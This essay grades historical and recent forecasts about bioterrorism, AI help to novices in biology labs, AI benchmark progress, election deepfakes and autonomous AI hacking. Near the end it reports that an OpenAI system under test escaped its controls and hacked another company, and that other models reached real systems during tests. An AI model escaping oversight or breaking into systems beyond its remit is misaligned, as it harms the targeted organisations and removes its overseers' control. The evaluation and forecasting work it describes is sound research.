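The best-known scenario in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) is an anthrax attack on Washington that kills between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending mainly on the weather.

The office estimated how many people a successful attack would kill, but not how likely anyone was to attempt one or how often an attempt would fail. Most of its report was about governments. The office thought the states then developing such weapons mainly endangered their neighbours, and that few if any would be able to deliver them reliably over more than about 1,000 kilometres within the next decade.

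A scenario with no probability is little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the chance of the attack were one in 1,000 a year, deaths would average 130 to 3,000 a year. If it were one in a million, they would average at most three a year.

The US health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $7 million in 1996 to about $160 million in 1999, according to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), although nobody had carried out a national assessment of the risk. GAO asked scientists and intelligence officials how hard it would be for terrorists without a government's help to kill or injure at least 1,000 people with biological agents. They said that most agents would require specialised knowledge at every stage, and that the terrorists might well harm themselves or be caught. GAO warned against basing programmes on worst cases alone.

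Three months later, an advisory panel that Congress had set up to judge how well the country could respond to such terrorism criticised the popular claim that an attack was a question of "not if, but when". In its *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999), the panel accepted that a catastrophe was possible but thought smaller attacks were more likely in the near term. It expected terrorists to go on preferring conventional explosives.

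Both reports drew on the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that employed trained scientists. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 12 people, far fewer than the cult intended. The largest biological attack in the United States had been in 1984, when a religious cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food, making 751 people ill but killing nobody.

### The anthrax letters

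In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, including postal workers who had only handled the mail. A Senate office building stayed closed for three months. Hoaxers had sent hundreds of fake anthrax threats in the few years before, as Ackerman and Pate point out in *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*, but nobody had previously mailed real anthrax.

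The letters fit the 1999 forecasts well. They killed few people but caused great fear and disruption, as the panel had expected of a smaller attack. The attacks of 11 September, which killed far more people using hijacked aircraft, also supported the panel's view that terrorists didn't need unconventional weapons.

The panel did less well at predicting who would attack. It had named religious extremists, cults and single-issue groups as the most likely users of such weapons. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who had died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

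Five deaths do not show that the 1993 scenario was exaggerated, because the sender may not have wanted to kill on that scale. Ackerman and Pate also describe a partly built biological weapons laboratory that American forces found in Afghanistan after invading. It contained no dangerous agents. The invasion may have prevented an attack, or the project might have failed anyway, and the public evidence does not show which.

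### Scoring odds that did not come true

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in weapons proliferation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites their estimate of a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Over ten years, they put the chance as high as 70%. Their average estimate for a major biological attack alone was about one in three over ten years.

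A commission created by Congress went further in December 2008. Its chairman, former senator Bob Graham, and his deputy, Jim Talent, warned that unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

No major biological attack is known to have happened by either deadline. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

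Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if no attack | Score if attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey: any of the four kinds of attack within ten years | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Commission: terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction by end of 2013 | just over 50% | just over 0.25 | just under 0.25 |
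| Lugar survey: major biological attack within ten years | 33% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| An imaginary sceptic | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

People get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an attack has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she lowers her answer to 10% to seem calm, or raises it to 50% to get attention, her expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

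But an average is only reliable over many forecasts, and here there are only a few, about overlapping events. The sceptic in the table has the best score if no attack occurs, but may just have been lucky. If the true chance of a major biological attack was one in three per decade, there was a 67% chance of a decade without one and a 44% chance of two such decades in a row.

Whether the forecasts came true also depends on which attacks count. In August 2013 a sarin attack by Syrian government forces near Damascus killed hundreds of people. If attacks by governments count, the 70% forecast came true and its score is 0.09 instead of 0.49. The commission specified terrorists, so the Syrian attack doesn't make its forecast true. In the spring of 2013 two Americans separately posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other officials, but nobody was hurt. An American law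 that the 1999 panel quotes defines a weapon of mass destruction as one meant or able to harm "a significant number of people", so the letters don't qualify.

The commission's warning was conditional on governments failing to act. Its defenders can't easily argue that governments did act, because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. The forecast also looks high compared with the base rate. The United States had two biological attacks in 25 years, in 1984 and 2001. At that rate, the chance of at least one more attack of any size within five years was 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Counting attacks in other countries would raise the figure, but few of those attacks had hurt anyone.

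The Brier score is even less useful for very small probabilities. If one expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, their scores after a year without one are 0.000009 and 0.000225. If the higher estimate were correct, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall below 5% only after about 200 years. Experts have given these two figures for epidemics in the age of AI.

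### A test score that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with a strong record in forecasting. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts also gave estimates that assumed AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving problems in virology experiments.

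*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not reach that score until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped write the test, then tried it on current models and found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, already matched the top team. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties.

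This forecast was wrong by at least five years. The respondents expected AI to reach most of the other abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks that by the time it published, AI could probably already give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which was another ability in the survey.

When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. The test score produced a higher estimate, 1.5%, though answering questions well is a much less dangerous ability. The difference may be noise in a group of 46, but many of the experts seem to have assumed that an AI with such a score would also be of great practical help, since their answers would not make sense otherwise. Adding protections on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA to the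 influenza scenario lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%.

Righetti estimated the narrower risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He multiplied estimates for each stage, such as how many people have the skills and how many of them would try. The result was 0.15% a year without further help from AI. It rose to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning. His 90% ranges were wide and overlapped, at 0.02 to 1.4% and 0.15 to 13%. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five forecasters) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

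### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other tools. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

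The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups came to the laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Active Site taught them safety and the basics of using AI, but not how to do the tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The AI models had their biological safety filters switched off, so the filters can't explain the results.

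Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). The difference is well within chance.

The AI group did better on other measures, with a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

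During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Who forecast best

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

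| Group | Core tasks done, internet only | Core tasks done, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the actual percentages, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', even though the virologists knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner because they do it every day. The groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance.

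The ranking changes when the forecasts are judged on how much AI would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0 and almost the same as the pooled estimate for the core tasks. Dividing one group median by another is a rough method, and in percentage points the superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller gain than the virologists. But the ratios mean that the virologists' largest error was about beginners rather than AI.

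Hong and colleagues made the same kind of mistake. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They point to research showing that forecasters generally overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so part of the error may have nothing to do with AI. But they were too pessimistic about growing cells, which they had expected to be hard for people without a teacher. More than half of the participants with only the internet managed it.

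Learning the trial's results changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. They had estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that "most forecasters" revised their estimates down slightly, but by the paper's own count 26 lowered them, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

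A small change is reasonable, because beginners with AI are only one possible source of an outbreak. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### What a small trial can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

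The trial is much better evidence against the forecasts for the AI group, because they were so far from the result. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The trial does not rule out the median forecast for the internet group, because at a true rate of 12% there was a 9% chance of five or fewer successes.

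A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. This excludes a gain as large as the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, at least for these people, tasks and models. (Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors, and he wrote METR's account of it.)

The setting made success easier than it would be in real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous project. But they could not study at home, had only eight weeks, and may have been less determined than somebody planning an attack. Many did not get the most out of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. METR concludes that trials may understate what people can do with AI in the real world and should not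 be the only basis for judging the risk.

The trial also included only novices. A trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The trial did not test whether AI would give such a person more dangerous help, and METR expects that to be much harder to test.

### Early on the test, weak in practice

The forecasters made two errors in opposite directions. AI matched a top team of virologists on a test at least five years before the median respondent expected it to. In a later trial, it gave beginners much less practical help than the median forecaster expected. Citing only one of these results can make the experts look complacent or alarmist.

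The two findings don't conflict, because the test measures only what the model can answer. A beginner also has to know what to ask, recognise bad advice, and carry out good advice with his own hands. Virologists wrote the test questions in technical language that a beginner would not use.

Estimates of the overall risk seem to have moved less than the first survey implied. Experts in that survey said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team. o3 had done this by the time the trial's forecasters gave their first estimates, yet their median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the second group included different people, many more of them superforecasters, and some may have expected safeguards to work. Still, it suggests that experts do not necessarily raise their estimates when AI gains the ability they had named.

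A second study from early 2026 measured uplift entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) contrasts this result with the lack of a clear gain in the laboratory. But the novices with AI did worse than the AI models alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models even on tasks with no physical work.

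In Anthropic's 2026 test of its model Claude Mythos Preview, participants with doctorates in biology averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI, compared with 0.37 using only the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. This is better evidence about skilled users than the Active Site trial, but it still measures only written work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews many such tests and focuses mainly on how far their scores are from an estimate of real danger.

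The most important new evidence about the trial comes from the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. As a result, many participants had failed before their lack of practice could matter. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

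That finding suggests that part of the barrier in the trial was the quality of the advice, which has improved quickly. This weakens the popular reading that laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach. The finding also makes the forecasters' latest predictions look cautious. After learning the 2025 result, they expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be right, since better advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory, but they may also have overcorrected after the weak result surprised them.

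No known epidemic has resulted from anyone's use of AI, but some uses have been worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). There were five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). They cannot be counted as five prevented attacks, because research that could support a weapon often has a peaceful purpose. A month earlier the company had removed about 85% of its top model's blocks on biology questions because they were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

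After scientists used AI to produce new viruses, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for several layers of defence while there is still a "window" to stop AI-enabled bioweapons. Like the warnings of the 1990s, this may be sound advice, but nobody can score it as a forecast without a date for when the window closes.

### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
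|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1993 | An anthrax attack on Washington could kill 130,000 to 3 million people | No attack on that scale; the 2001 letters killed five | Medical stockpiles and training, mostly after 1995 | Size: cannot be scored. Event: no claim |
| GAO and the advisory panel, 1999 | Mass casualties would be hard for terrorists to cause; smaller attacks are more likely in the near term | The 2001 letters killed five people and made 17 others ill | The same, with much more spending after 2001 | Ability: cannot be scored, though consistent with events. Event and size: about right for the near term |
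| Experts in the Lugar survey, 2005 | About one chance in three of a major biological attack within ten years | None known | Biodefence programmes and controls on dangerous microbes | Event: cannot be scored on one outcome; Brier score 0.11 |
| Graham and Talent's commission, 2008 | Terrorists will more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, unless governments act | No such attack, unless harmless ricin letters count | Some, which the commission graded as poor | Event: cannot be scored on one outcome, though it looks too high; Brier score just over 0.25 |
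| Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | AI will not match a top virology team on a test until after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 | None that affected the test | Ability, as measured by the test: too low |
| Forecasters of the Active Site trial, 2025 | 27% of beginners will complete the core tasks with AI, and 12% without | 5.2% did with AI, and 6.6% without | Safety filters switched off for the trial | Ability, as practical help to beginners: too high for the models of mid-2025 |
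| The institute's experts, 2025 | 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028, or 1.5% if AI matches a top virology team | The deadline has not passed | Safeguards on AI models and some screening of DNA orders | Event: cannot be scored |

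## Forecasts of AI progress, fake media and AI hacking

AI passed the virology test and many others years before forecasters expected. Forecasters also underestimated its progress in mathematics, programming and hacking. Two well-known warnings of harm, that AI would flood the internet with propaganda and that fake videos would disrupt elections, have so far proved overstated. Warnings about AI hacking are harder to judge because the ability is new and attackers have only begun to use it.

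### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The table gives the chance forecasters had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached on three standard tests.

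| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the four results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

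The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in the first field and less accurate in the second.

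The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accurate short-term forecasters do not share a view of the long-term dangers. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the main risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so the study could have missed a weak link. Still, forecasters' accuracy on questions like the Olympiad cannot settle disagreements about AI catastrophe.

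### Eighteen months of faster progress

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored more recent predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
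| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

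According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd blames his own errors partly on misreading percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test looks negligible, but it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles at a steady rate can therefore look flat for years and then seem to leap.

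Todd published in October 2026, before many of the deadlines had passed, which biases the count toward forecasts that were too low. If AI passes a December target in April, the forecast is already known to be too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until December is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. This bias affects the number of misses, but it cannot explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

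Some older forecasts overestimated AI progress. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

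### GPT-2 and machine-written propaganda

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user starts, but declined to release the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10.

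The staged release probably does not explain the lack of misuse. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of propaganda followed. Meta's far more capable LLaMA model became widely available in 2023 and caused similar alarm. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, there was no evidence by late 2024 that such models had persuaded voters on a large scale.

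OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do. Later in 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used it to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal agency's website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

People have since used stronger models to do some of what the company feared. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models, and that none had gained a large audience by doing so. OpenAI can see only its own customers and has an interest in reporting that its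 products do little harm, but other researchers have also found few campaigns that reached many people. Propaganda needs readers who trust it, so the volume of text that AI supplies helps it less than it helps spam.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is an AI-made picture, recording or video of something a real person never did or said. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI-manipulated content "could destabilize societies". About half the world's population lived in countries with national elections that year.

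In the Knight institute's essay, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in elections that *WIRED* recorded worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, some of which were parodies. In 19 of the 22 cases where campaigns or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently aimed to improve their material, for example by translating a speech. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that somebody could have made something similar without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

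Other counts were also low. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes had little impact on 2024 elections* cites a *Financial Times* review that found the same pattern around the world. Among the falsehoods about the American election that the News Literacy Project tracked, seven times as many used simple methods, such as misleading cuts, as used AI.

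These databases omit any deepfake that fooled everybody, and they miss much of what people share in private messages. The German Marshall Fund started counting in September 2023 and listed 133 cases. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the amount of ordinary political falsehood.

Precautions may have helped a little. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone determined to make such a picture could use a free model with no such filter, so refusals by a few companies cannot explain the lack of disruption. A better explanation, from researchers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that AI lowers the already low cost of producing falsehoods but does not make them easier to distribute or more welcome to people who disagree with them.

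The most serious case of 2024 fits this explanation. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. The alleged manipulation relied on networks of accounts and paid promotion to distribute content, and deepfakes played little part.

Evidence from 2025 is similar, though it consists of individual cases. A few days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted and quickly deleted an AI-made advertisement attacking Zohran Mamdani, who went on to win.

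The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that observers have overestimated AI's effect on election results. *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer report on the same evidence, adds that the alarm itself could reduce trust in democracy.

The strongest reason to keep the question open comes from experiments with chatbots, which can persuade voters without fake video. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that talking to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which most voters would have no reason to do. But more than a billion people now talk to companies' models, so reaching voters may be less of an obstacle than it was for deepfakes.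 Counts from 2024 therefore cannot show what happened in the elections of 2026 or what will happen in later ones.

Fake media have done more harm outside politics, so experts who looked mainly for effects on elections focused on the wrong victims. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were pornography made without the subject's consent. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

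### When could AI break into a network alone?

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years, but that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. In May 2025, it judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

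For a while the forecast looked sound. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but people still made the main decisions, and only a few of the attempts succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build a much harder network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists reviewed Zero Energy's design and nobody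 planted a way in for attackers.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of the company's risk scale.

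The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released versions. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. All 23 successes also came from one network. They are good evidence that the two models can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about how many real companies they could successfully attack.

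A second set of tests shows a less abrupt change. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier.

Part of the suddenness in the AISI results may come from the arithmetic of long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of completing each, and one failure ends the attempt:

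- 90% per step: 0.90³² = 3% overall
- 95% per step: 0.95³² = 19% overall
- 99% per step: 0.99³² = 72% overall

These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step. But they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure into usual success. This makes it hard to predict from earlier failures when models will gain an ability such as hacking without human help.

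AI has also broken into real systems without being told to. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system under test escaped its controls and hacked another company in July 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. The NCSC's forecast therefore seems to have underestimated AI's ability, although it gave the outcome it called unlikely about a 30% chance.

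### Harm from AI hacking

Cyberattacks have increased more slowly than AI scores on hacking tests. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking and cyber defence within months. Software makers then released patches at a record rate, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

That began to change in the autumn. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It gave no count, but said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with easily detected tools and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. These attacks did real harm, but they did not require the ability that AISI measured on Zero Energy.

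Attackers without access to the leading companies' unprotected models depend largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. AISI found that these trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. If open-weight models stayed less than ten months behind, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear by the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

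A run of computer failures in November 2026 shows how easily people could misjudge forecasts of AI hacking. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected AI, but the Associated Press reported that officials and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. AI may have contributed indirectly, since organisations are hurrying to repair flaws it has found, and hasty repairs can break things, as some Y2K repairs did before 2000. An outage caused by such a repair is a side effect of the precautions and does not count as a correct forecast of an attack.

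In the newest warning, from November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports the agency's view that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. A fair test of this forecast in late 2028 will need to distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones, and attacks that AI made possible from those it only made cheaper.

### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
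|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of AI reaching Olympiad gold level by 2025 | Two companies' systems did so in July 2025 | None that affected the result | Ability: too low |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI will not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054 | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof | None that affected the result | Ability: too low |
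| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam on a large scale | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019; later models produced spam and some propaganda | Staged release, which others' copy of the model undercut | Ability: about right. Event: too high for GPT-2. Size: no figure given |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information, amplified by AI, is the most severe short-term risk and could destabilise societies | A few dozen viral deepfakes in the elections studied, with no known effect on a result | Refusals and labels by some companies | Ability: about right. Event and size: too high for AI's part in the 2024 elections; **open** for 2026 and later |
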